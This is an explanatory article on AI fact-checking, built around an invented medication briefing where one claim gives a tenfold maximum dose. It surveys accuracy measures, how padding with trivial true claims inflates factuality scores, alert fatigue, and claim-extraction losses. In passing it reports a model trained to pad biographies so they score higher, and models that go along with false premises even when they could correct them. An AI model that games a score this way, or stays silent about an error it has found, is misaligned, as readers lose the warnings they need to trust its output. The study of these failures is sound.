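# Detecting a single false claim among many true ones in AI fact-checking

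## The task, a worked example and the terms it needs

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether the statements in a text are true. Researchers first built such tools to help journalists check political speeches and viral posts. Since large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came into wide use, much of the work has turned to checking text that LLMs write, and the checker is now often an LLM too. LLM text reads smoothly whether or not it is right. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM errors, notes that even experts in medicine and law can find the false parts hard to spot.

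In one case of the task, nearly everything in a long text is true, but one statement is false and dangerous. An AI checker has to find that statement, decide to mention it, and do so in a way the reader will take in.

### A briefing with one false claim

The following example and its numbers are invented. A patient with a new prescription asks an AI system only whether to take the medicine with food. The system writes a briefing of 100 claims covering what the medicine treats, how it works, its side effects, its interactions and how to store it. Ninety-nine of the claims are true, including the ones about food. Claim 63 is false because it gives the maximum daily dose as 400 milligrams instead of 40.

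The patient did not ask about dose and may never read as far as claim 63, or may read it in passing and remember the number weeks later, when symptoms flare up and the patient is considering another tablet. A second AI system, the verifier, checks the briefing before the patient sees it.

Errors of this size do occur. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* compared chatbots on ten cases that called for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic, and ChatGPT's answer was unsafe in nine of them. In one case the safe maximum was 40 mg of lidocaine, and ChatGPT and Copilot both gave 270 mg. People also make tenfold errors, usually by misplacing a decimal point. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Six involved a misplaced decimal point, and five of those six produced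 ten times the intended infusion rate. Chatbots can also get questions like the patient's wrong. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, ChatGPT answered that patients could take the HIV drug ainovirine with or without a meal, but the official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach.

### Claims, verdicts and flags

A *claim* is a statement in the text that someone can check on its own as true or false. "It does not have a king" is not yet a claim in this sense, because nobody can check it without knowing what "it" refers to; the example comes from Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Factcheck-Bench*, who replace the pronoun with "Canada" first. They also concede that where one claim ends and the next begins is partly a matter of taste, so a different way of cutting up the same briefing might yield 90 claims or 120. (How a verifier does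 the cutting, and what it can lose on the way, is a subject in itself.)

For each claim, the verifier returns a *verdict*: supported, contradicted, or undecided if the evidence is missing or conflicts. A *flag* is a warning shown to the reader that a claim is probably false. The verifier can return a verdict that no reader sees.

Suppose the verifier labels four of the 100 claims "contradicted" and flags them. One is claim 63, and the other three are true claims it got wrong. It labels 90 claims "supported" and leaves six true ones undecided and unflagged.

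| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1 (claim 63) | 0 | 1 |
| True claims | 3 | 96 | 99 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- *Recall* is the share of false claims that the verifier flags: 1 of 1, or 100%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags: 3 of 99, or about 3%.
- The *precision of flags* is the share of flagged claims that are in fact false: 1 of 4, or 25%.
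- *Prevalence* is the share of all claims in the text that are false: 1 of 100, or 1%. It describes the briefing and does not depend on the verifier.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with precision. Here the verifier wrongly flags only 3% of the true claims, which is its false-alarm rate, but three of its four flags are wrong, so its precision is 25%. Precision is low because the text contains far more true claims than false ones. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a false alarm involving a woman who took a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet of perindopril each morning to reach 6 mg. The AI system flagged the two prescriptions as duplicates and recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

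Published figures for these measures seldom come from texts with a prevalence near 1%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared an automatic judge with human annotators in spotting contradictions in answers about images. The judge's recall for contradictions was 78.3% and its precision was 63.4%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for any of the four. A verifier that called every claim in the briefing true would be right 99 times in 100 but have a recall of zero. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested a dummy judge on medical answers that physicians had marked against a list of criteria. The judge, which always answered "met", agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time but caught none of the failures.

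In a single briefing with one false claim, recall can only be 0% or 100%. Any figure in between is an average over many errors, which may be of very different kinds. For example, in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. One automatic grader detected 91% of the faults, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

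### The steps of a verifier

A verifier extracts the claims from a text, finds evidence on each, reaches a verdict on each, and chooses what to report. The first three steps follow human practice. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, cite a 2014 description in which a checker picks out statements, turns them into questions, gathers evidence and arrives at a verdict. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) still treats claims, evidence and verdicts as the frame for current research. Systems differ more in what they do after the verdict. Wang and colleagues, who divide the work into eight smaller steps, end with a corrected version of the text. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, describes a sequence that ends with a short explanation, and a proposal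 to add a full article for the public. Nakov and colleagues report that human fact-checkers make most of their choices before they check anything, by weighing the harm a claim could do against the effort of checking it. A verifier that checks all 100 claims chooses afterwards, when it decides which results to show.

### What the verifier compares a claim with

Whether a verifier finds claim 63 false depends on what it compares the claim with. Zhang and colleagues sort LLM errors by what they conflict with: the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established knowledge about the world. A verifier can check claim 63 for each of these conflicts.

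Suppose the verifier checks the briefing **against a supplied source**, the manufacturer's leaflet that the AI system used to write it. The leaflet gives 40 mg and claim 63 gives 400 mg, so the verdict is "contradicted". This is about as easy as checking gets, but the verdict depends on the leaflet. If the leaflet misprints the dose as 400 mg, the verdict is "supported", and if it doesn't cover dose, the verdict is "undecided". A true claim can also count as an error. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is marked wrong. Researchers call agreement with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this usage from earlier work because some authors had been using the two words interchangeably.

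**Checking against the world** means looking for outside evidence, such as the regulator's product information. If the verifier finds the right page, that page contradicts claim 63, whatever the leaflet contains. The difficulty is finding the entry for this medicine, in this form, for this kind of patient, and deciding which source to trust when two disagree. Zhang and colleagues give the lack of a single authoritative source as one reason errors about the world are harder to handle than errors about a supplied text.

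Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at the other. Cheng and colleagues scored models on long answers that had to stick to a given document and, separately, on factual questions answered from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the documents and 30.6% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. These tests measured how well 2025 models write answers, so they are indirect evidence about verifiers. Still, it is hard to explain these results by one test being harder, because each model did better on a different test.

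**Within the text.** The verifier can also look for claims in the briefing that contradict each other. This takes no outside evidence, but it catches claim 63 only if some other claim clashes with it. If claim 12 reads "each tablet contains 10 mg; take no more than four a day", then the text implies a maximum of 40 mg and the conflict is there to find. If nothing else in the briefing touches on dose, the check has nothing to work with. And if the AI system went on to calculate from its own wrong figure, and wrote that a patient may take up to forty tablets a day, the two false claims would agree with each other. (The running example has only one false claim, so it leaves this case aside.)

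The best figures here on how often an error leaves such a trace come from arithmetic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to maths word problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the rest, every equation was true and the mistake lay elsewhere. One solution, for example, multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, and then made no further errors. The share may be quite different for medical briefings, but there too a within-text check has no basis for flagging a wrong number that fits the text around it.

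### Three ways to fail

**The verifier misses the error.** It marks claim 63 as supported or undecided, so the error goes unreported. This can happen because a model may scrutinize a wrong figure less than a missing one. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to work out a total in dollars from a problem that contained no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it could not determine the total. When the question added an invented price of $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without comment. A maximum dose of 400 mg is likewise specific, plausible in form and ready to use. Automatic graders can also miss dose errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a medical answer containing a safe instruction with a version whose dose is a hundred times too high. A grader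 working from a list of criteria gave the two indistinguishable scores.

**The verifier finds the error but does not report it.** The verdict on claim 63 is "contradicted", but the message to the patient covers only food. A designer can cause this deliberately by telling the system to keep to the question. A claim's *relevance* is whether it bears on what the reader asked or will do, and its *materiality* is how much harm follows if it is false and the reader believes it. Claim 63 has nothing to do with the question but could put the patient in hospital, so a filter based only on the question drops the one verdict that matters.

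An LLM may also stay silent without any such filter. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave a small Italian model, Minerva-7B, falsehoods about 25 facts in five different phrasings. The model went along with the falsehood on 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but on only one to four when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth. So the model could give the right answer for most of these facts, but whether it did depended on the question. This is close to the patient's situation, though the evidence is one preprint on one small model that was answering questions, not checking a document.

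Larger models show the same outward behaviour. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models available in December 2025 that reason step by step before answering left 26–42% of the false assumptions in users' questions unchallenged. The figure does not separate errors the models failed to recognise from errors they could have corrected but did not. Someone who sees only a verifier's final message cannot tell the two apart either. The distinction matters because a verifier that missed claim 63 needs better evidence or better judgement, while one that found it but did not report it needs a different rule for reporting.

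**The verifier reports the error where the reader does not notice it.** The flag on claim 63 is in row 63 of a table of 100 verdicts, or in small grey type under the permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. Drawing on earlier research on warnings, *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that a disclaimer works only when people notice it, understand it and see it as relevant to their decision. It also notes that people who repeatedly see similar warnings start to treat them as background text.

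Noticing may not be enough either. In an experiment with 669 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up warnings about how AI can distort a person's writing. The writers had to acknowledge the warning before they could edit an AI-written paragraph, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Those warnings were about AI writing in general, and a flag that marks one sentence and gives the correct dose might well do better.

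A verifier can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, and the success rates multiply. Suppose a verifier finds 95% of errors like claim 63 and reports 90% of those it finds, and half of readers notice the report. Then about 43% of readers get the warning (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50). Perfect detection would raise that to 45%. If instead 80% of readers noticed the report, it would rise to 68%.

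## How average scores and full reports hide one false claim

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a long AI-written text as the share of its claims that are true. A developer who wants to show more can publish the verdict on every claim. The score and the verdicts for the briefing can both be entirely correct, and the patient may still not know that claim 63 is false.

### A score of 99%

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the single number its standard form. Their method splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and looks up each one in a source that readers trust. The score is a fraction:

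score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the text

For the briefing that is 99 ÷ 100, or 99%. (They call the score "factual precision", which is a different thing from the precision of flags.)

The score worked well enough for the texts of the time. Min and colleagues had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. When texts contain that many errors, a gap of 13 points is a good reason to prefer one system to another. But correcting claim 63 in the briefing would add only one point to its score. The briefing would still score 99% if its only false claim were instead about the colour of the tablet.

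Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every fact has the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, is based on the same assumption.

A checker can produce an accurate average score without being good at spotting errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, and the best one for each system came within two points of the human score. As a checker, ChatGPT labeled individual facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its scores often came out too high. The smaller model's errors were more balanced, and its average was closer to the human score for two of the three systems. Even labels assigned at random gave a score within 8.3 points of the human one for biographies written by ChatGPT.

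The verifier in the running example has the same problem in reverse. It labelled 90 claims "supported", so the briefing scores 90%. If someone corrected claim 63, the false one, and the verifier accepted the correction, the score would rise only to 91%, because the other nine missing points come from true claims that the verifier flagged by mistake or left undecided.

### Padding raises the score

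A text with one false claim among ten scores 90%. If it gains 90 true claims, the score rises to 99%, but the error is still there. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can score 100%.

Researchers trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies badly on purpose, either by stating obvious facts or by repeating easy ones. Its ordinary biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, while the obvious ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% by stating obvious facts. In another experiment, the researchers gave each supported claim in ordinary biographies a 50% chance of being made false, then appended padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies outscored the originals.

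One remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The filter drops any claim that follows from another and favours claims that are hard to guess from near-certainties such as "this person is famous". After filtering, the score for obvious facts fell from 83.0% to 36.2% and the score for repeated facts from 78.0% to 21.9%, while the score for ordinary biographies fell by only about four points. With a different checker that relies on web search, the score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, while the score for ordinary biographies barely changed. This suggests that medical answers contain more easy or repeated claims, though the filter may also discard some useful ones.

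The filter wouldn't help much with the briefing. Its true claims about side effects, interactions and storage are mostly distinct and informative, so the filter would keep them. Even if it removed half of them, the briefing would still score 98% with one false claim among 50.

Some automatic scores rise even when the added text contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. Scores from several specialised checkers rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when a person corrected a real error. In an example chosen to be striking, one checker's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to judge the summaries directly, the phrases barely changed its scores. Many verifiers are now prompted LLMs, so empty phrases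 may be less of a problem than before. Better models won't fix dilution by true claims, because even a flawless verifier would score the briefing at 99%.

### When the false claim is the answer itself

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scores register an error in the main point of an answer, which ought to be the easiest kind to register. Its dataset, VITALERRORS, uses 6,733 queries from six existing collections. Some are open-ended ("Tell me a bio of F. Scott Fitzgerald") and some have a single answer ("Who is the author of *The Great Gatsby*?"). GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each query, then produced two altered versions, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it but kept the rest of the text.

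For example, one query asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The falsified version changed "Apache" in the original answer to "Sioux" but still described his band as Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence, so some of these errors leave a contradiction that a verifier could find in the text.

Besides FActScore, Wanner and colleagues tried their own measures, called VITAL. An LLM labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the query, without considering whether it is true. One VITAL measure is the share of vital claims that the source supports. Another records whether any vital claim in the answer lacks support. The table gives percentages, and in the last two rows a higher figure means more answers with a problem.

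| Measure | Queries | Unaltered | Key fact omitted | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore | Single-answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims supported | Open-ended | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Vital claims supported | Single-answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Any vital claim unsupported | Open-ended | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Any vital claim unsupported | Single-answer | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

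FActScore fell by about five points on open-ended queries and six on single-answer ones when the key fact was false. It barely changed when the key fact was missing, because it counts only the claims that are present. The six-point drop is roughly what we would expect from changing one sentence. The single-answer replies contained about 22 claims each, so one false claim lowers the score by 4.5 points, and changing one sentence can make more than one claim false. In a text of 100 claims, one false claim would lower the score by only about one point.

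Wanner and colleagues could see even the six-point drop only because they had both versions of each answer and averaged over thousands of answers. Someone who sees a score of 77% for a single answer can't tell whether its main point is wrong or a few side details are.

The "any vital claim unsupported" measure doesn't average across claims, so extra true claims can't dilute the error. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified single-answer replies, but it also flagged 45.0% of the unaltered ones, and it is unclear what that second figure means.

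Some of those answers were probably wrong to begin with, in which case the measure was right to mark them. GPT-4o wrote them, and Wanner and colleagues describe no check on their accuracy before the alterations. Others may have been true but missing from the documents used for checking, because the measure treats a claim that the source doesn't cover like one that it contradicts. GPT-4o also did the checking and may have misjudged some claims. A few such mistakes could mark many answers, because rejecting a single vital claim is enough to mark an answer. Unaltered single-answer replies had 4.3 vital claims on average. If the checker wrongly rejected 13% of true vital claims, independently of one another, that alone would mark about 45% of entirely correct answers.

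A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the 45.0% without knowing which unaltered answers were correct. But the figure does mean that the measure, as tested, would be a poor way to detect a false claim on its own. The gap was even narrower on open-ended queries, where an unaltered answer had about 11 vital claims, with 52.7% for unaltered answers and 73.8% for falsified ones.

The bigger problem for the patient is that VITAL judges a claim's importance by its relevance to the query, while claim 63 is dangerous because of its materiality. In one of the paper's examples, the query is who wrote a song, and the LLM labels the song's release date "less important". If the LLM ranked the briefing's claims for someone who wants to know about food, it would very likely give claim 63 the same label. The measure would then check the claims about food, which are all true, and pass the briefing.

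A score could weight claims by the harm they would do if false. Claim 63 would have to count as much as 50 ordinary claims to lower the briefing's score from 99% to 66% (99 ÷ 149). Wanner and colleagues considered weighting claims by their importance to the query, but say it isn't clear where such weights should come from. I see no obvious reason why weights for harm would be easier to set, and the patient still couldn't tell from a score of 66% which claim to ignore.

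### One warning among 100 verdicts

Publishing every verdict avoids averaging altogether. For the briefing the result would be a table of 100 rows, and the part around claim 63 might look like this:

| Line | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Store the tablets below 25 °C. | Supported |
| 61 | Keep the tablets in their original packaging. | Supported |
| 62 | The usual starting dose is 10 mg once a day. | Supported |
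| 63 | The maximum dose is 400 mg a day. | Contradicted |
| 64 | The tablets work equally well in the morning and the evening. | Undecided |
| 65 | Do not use the tablets after the expiry date. | Supported |

The table is right about claim 63, but at five seconds a row, the patient would take more than five minutes to reach it and may stop at the row that answers the question about food. Stopping early is risky in general, because Min and colleagues found that all three systems made more errors towards the end of the biographies they generated.

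A patient who does read on will also see the verifier's three wrong flags. If they check the first claim marked as contradicted against the leaflet and find that the briefing was right, they have a reason to take the next warning less seriously.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software provides a great deal of evidence about frequent warnings of little value. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn about an allergy, a drug interaction or a dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Alert fatigue* means that doctors respond less to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, notes that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* describes the danger that doctors will ignore important alerts along with unimportant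 ones.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For dose alerts, the kind closest to claim 63, the range was 82% to 96.8%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found a similar rate at a Saudi hospital in 2020, where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

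These override rates may include alerts that doctors read and correctly decided didn't apply. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of dose-alert overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care, from a system that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40%. The researchers then sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Being right about two times in three may make the habit of overriding hard to break. The remaining overrides exposed patients to risks including toxic effects on the heart and sharp falls in blood pressure.

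The main lesson for a verifier is that wrong flags can lead readers to dismiss the correct ones too. If three flags in four are wrong, as in the running example, a reader who dismisses them all will be right about most of them but will still believe that 400 mg is the maximum. How quickly readers would start dismissing every flag is less certain. Doctors see prescribing alerts for years, whereas the patient may read only one list, so a pharmacist who uses the verifier every day is a closer comparison. The list is also easier to ignore than an alert, because a doctor has to act to get past an alert, while a reader can skip line 63 without noticing it.

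### Rare targets in visual search

A different line of research, on visual search, is relevant to the 90 rows marked "Supported", which aren't alerts. In these experiments, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that lowering prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The usual explanation is that people can still tell a target from other objects but demand more evidence before they say one is present. They may also stop searching sooner.

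Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

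Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. The group with rare targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering caused the misses is weaker than the title suggests. Still, a reader's attention seems likely to drift over 62 rows nearly all marked "Supported".

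Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard study in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A patient gets no such feedback from a list of verdicts, but Dewis and colleagues found the effect without feedback, so patients may still show it.

The bigger difference is that the verifier has already labelled line 63. In these experiments, people have to recognise the target themselves, hundreds of times. The patient only has to notice the word "Contradicted", and a designer could print that row in red or move it to the top. The research fits better when a pharmacist checks the "Supported" rows for the verifier's mistakes, because those are rare, unlabelled and look like everything around them.

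None of these studies tested people reading a list of fact-checking verdicts, so they don't show how many patients would miss line 63. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving one group the full list and another group the same list with the dose warning at the top, then asking both groups the next day what the maximum dose is.

### The case for the full report

It is still worth producing all 100 verdicts. If the verifier had wrongly marked claim 63 as supported, no warning would appear, but a pharmacist could find the mistake in the full record. An auditor also needs the verdicts on true claims to calculate the false-alarm rate. And when everything is published, no one has decided out of sight what the patient gets to know.

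The verifier could keep a complete record but show the patient the error first. It could open with a sentence such as "The maximum dose is 40 mg a day, not 400 mg as the briefing states", quote the leaflet, and link to the other verdicts, so an auditor could still read them all. Poly and colleagues similarly recommend that prescribing software rank alerts by potential harm, give a clear recommendation and explain what triggered the alert.

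A short first message again requires the developer to choose what to include, and people can check that choice only by following the link, which most patients probably won't do. The developer therefore needs a defensible rule for which true claims to leave out, and has to consider what patients will conclude about claims that carry no warning. Auditing also has limits, because people are bad at searching for a rare mistake, as a pharmacist checking 90 "Supported" rows has to do. Reading the few claims that could cause serious harm, with the evidence for each, is likely to work better than reading all 90 in order.

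## Extracting and checking claims without losing the false one

A patient can overlook claim 63 in a list of verdicts, but the verifier can also lose the claim before giving it a verdict. Suppose the briefing says, "If your symptoms persist, your doctor may raise the dose, but adults taking the tablets at home should never take more than 400 mg a day." Before looking for evidence, the verifier decides whether the sentence contains anything to check, splits it into claims and restores the context each claim needs. It can lose the false claim about the dose at any of these steps or later, usually without an error message.

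### Choosing what to check

Many verifiers begin by discarding sentences with nothing to check, such as greetings and opinions. Wang and colleagues tested this step by asking ChatGPT which of the 311 sentences in 94 ChatGPT answers contained a factual statement. It rejected 46 of the 277 that did, about 17%. Keeping all 311 sentences would have been more accurate (89.1% against 81.4%) and would have kept every factual statement. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but it still isn't obvious that a verifier looking for one dangerous error should skip any sentences to save effort.

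The dose sentence is at particular risk of being discarded because it is phrased as an instruction. Wang and colleagues class imperatives as "not a claim", along with questions and exclamations, so a verifier that follows their scheme could drop "never take more than 400 mg a day". Medical writing is full of such sentences. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, tried VeriScore, an extractor designed for general text, on 300 chatbot answers to medical questions. The answers were expanded versions of doctors' replies, so nearly all of them should have contained something to check, but VeriScore found no claims in 44 of them. A verifier that finds no claims in an answer has nothing to flag, so its report looks the same as one on an answer with no errors.

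### Splitting the sentence

The dose sentence contains two important claims: a doctor may raise the dose if symptoms persist, and the maximum for adults at home is 400 mg a day. An extractor that splits the sentence further might produce "the dose has a maximum", "the maximum applies to adults" and "the maximum is 400". The first two are true. The third has lost its unit, so the verifier may be unable to look it up. It could then return two "supported" verdicts and one "undecided" without flagging anything.

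Huang and colleagues call a claim *incomplete* if it has lost a condition or modifier it needs. Their example is a sentence advising that a doctor may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. With the prompt that Min and colleagues wrote for biographies, GPT-4o-mini split this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". Incomplete claims tend to pass because a very general statement matches many documents, so the verifier marks it true.

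Huang and colleagues wrote a new prompt with instructions against such errors and eight worked medical examples. Two annotators judged 17 of 75 claims from the biography prompt incomplete, compared with 4 of 39 from the new prompt. These claims came from only three answers, so the figures are a rough guide.

Splitting claims too little also causes errors. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can extract and judge promises in companies' stock-market filings, lists "merged claims" among the faults it found. If the verifier keeps the dose sentence whole, it may find evidence that doctors can raise the dose but none about the maximum. Wang and colleagues have a separate label for evidence that supports only part of a claim. However, when a model they were testing almost never used that label, they merged it with full support to make the task easier. A verifier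 in real use that did the same could accept the whole sentence, including the false half, because the evidence supports the true half.

### How Claimify measures what an extractor keeps

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extraction method from Microsoft Research, and a way of scoring any extractor. Claimify processes each sentence with three LLM prompts. In *selection*, the LLM drops sentences with nothing verifiable and trims unverifiable parts from the others. In *disambiguation*, it looks for phrases with more than one reading and checks whether the user's question and the nearby sentences settle which one is right. In *decomposition*, it writes the claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "The maximum dose [of this medicine] for adults at home is 400 mg a day".

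Metropolitansky and Larson score extracted claims on three properties, including entailment and coverage. *Entailment* means that if the original text is true, the claim must be true too. *Coverage* means that the claims include the verifiable information and leave out the rest. Earlier tests usually measured only whether an extractor identified sentences that contained something to check. An extractor that turned "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" would score as well on those tests as one that kept the numbers. Metropolitansky and Larson instead have an LLM break each sentence into elements, here the 50 stars, the 13 stripes and the opinion that the flag is iconic, and check which elements appear in the claims. For the dose sentence, the claim "the medicine has a maximum dose" would fail this test, although it would pass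 the older ones.

They tested Claimify and three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for the extraction and most of the scoring.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable elements kept | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
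| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

Claimify has the best overall accuracy on elements, at 87.9%, against 76.9% for the second-best method, DnD. But overall accuracy includes credit for leaving out opinions, which doesn't help keep claim 63. DnD keeps more of the verifiable elements, but it produces more than twice as many claims to check, and about one in nine of them doesn't follow from the text. A verifier could then flag an error that isn't in the briefing.

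Claimify lost about one verifiable element in eight. If every element were equally likely to be lost, claim 63 would have a 12% chance of being lost before any search for evidence. The published scores don't separate numbers from vaguer details, so numbers may be lost more or less often than that. The scores also cover only the 81% of sentences where the LLM and human annotators agreed on whether there was anything to check. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the test and the winning method, although their manual review of 80 sentences agreed with 97% of the LLM's coverage labels.

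Their third property concerns missing context, which they count as a fault only if restoring it would change the verdict. For each claim, an LLM writes a second version with as much context as possible. The system searches for evidence on each version and compares the verdicts. Suppose the extractor drops "tablets at home" from the dose claim, and hospitals may give up to 400 mg a day of the same drug by infusion. The short claim passes because a hospital page supports it, but the full claim fails.

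By this test, about 80.5% of Claimify's claims had a desirable result, compared with 78 to 79% for the other extractors, a much smaller difference than on coverage. The dangerous cases, where the short version passed and the full version failed, made up 6.5% of Claimify's claims with Google search and 7.5% with Bing. Another 7 to 8% passed in both versions, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of a president's immigration policies. A search might find support for it on a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

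Claimify also deliberately drops a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if it can't resolve an ambiguity. This affected 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. The policy avoids checking the wrong reading, but if the dose sentence had begun "If they persist" and nothing nearby explained "they", Claimify could have dropped the dose because of the unclear pronoun. Marking the sentence "undecided" would keep it in the record. Long lists are also a problem because, as Metropolitansky and Larson note, the few sentences Claimify receives as context may not include the line that introduces the list. In a briefing, that line might be "For adults:".

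### Looking for evidence and reaching a verdict

A search can return the wrong evidence even for a complete claim. Wang and colleagues collected five passages from Google for each of 661 claims, and 62% of them were irrelevant. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their medical sources after searches returned plot points from films and television series. For claim 63, a page about the infusion is more dangerous than a film plot because it covers the right drug and gives a maximum dose of 400 mg.

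The search often finds nothing useful. Annotators couldn't decide 222 of Wang and colleagues' 661 claims from the passages the system had found, and had to search by hand. Of those 222 claims, 125 turned out to be true, 76 false and 21 impossible to settle. Since the dataset had 472 true claims and 159 false ones, automatic search had failed for about 26% of the true claims and 48% of the false ones. One plausible reason is that no pages match a query built from a false statement.

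On those figures, a verifier that treats "no evidence found" as "supported" would pass nearly half of the false claims by default. Treating a failed search as a contradiction could instead produce about 26 false alarms in the briefing. It is better to record the claim as undecided and search again. The annotators' results suggest a second search is worth the effort, since it settled all but 21 of the 222. Current search tools are probably better than the 2024 system, which would lower both percentages but not change which default is safer.

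The best verifier in that test, GPT-4 with Google search, caught 80% of the false claims, and 52% of the claims it flagged were false. Wang and colleagues had chosen answers with many errors, so both figures could be different for a briefing with only one. Extraction losses would lower the share of false claims caught to about 70% with an extractor that keeps 87.6% of verifiable elements (0.876 × 0.80). The 87.6% and 80% come from different texts, so 70% is only an illustration, but it shows why testing the verdict step alone can overstate how many false claims the whole system catches.

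### Reading the whole document at once

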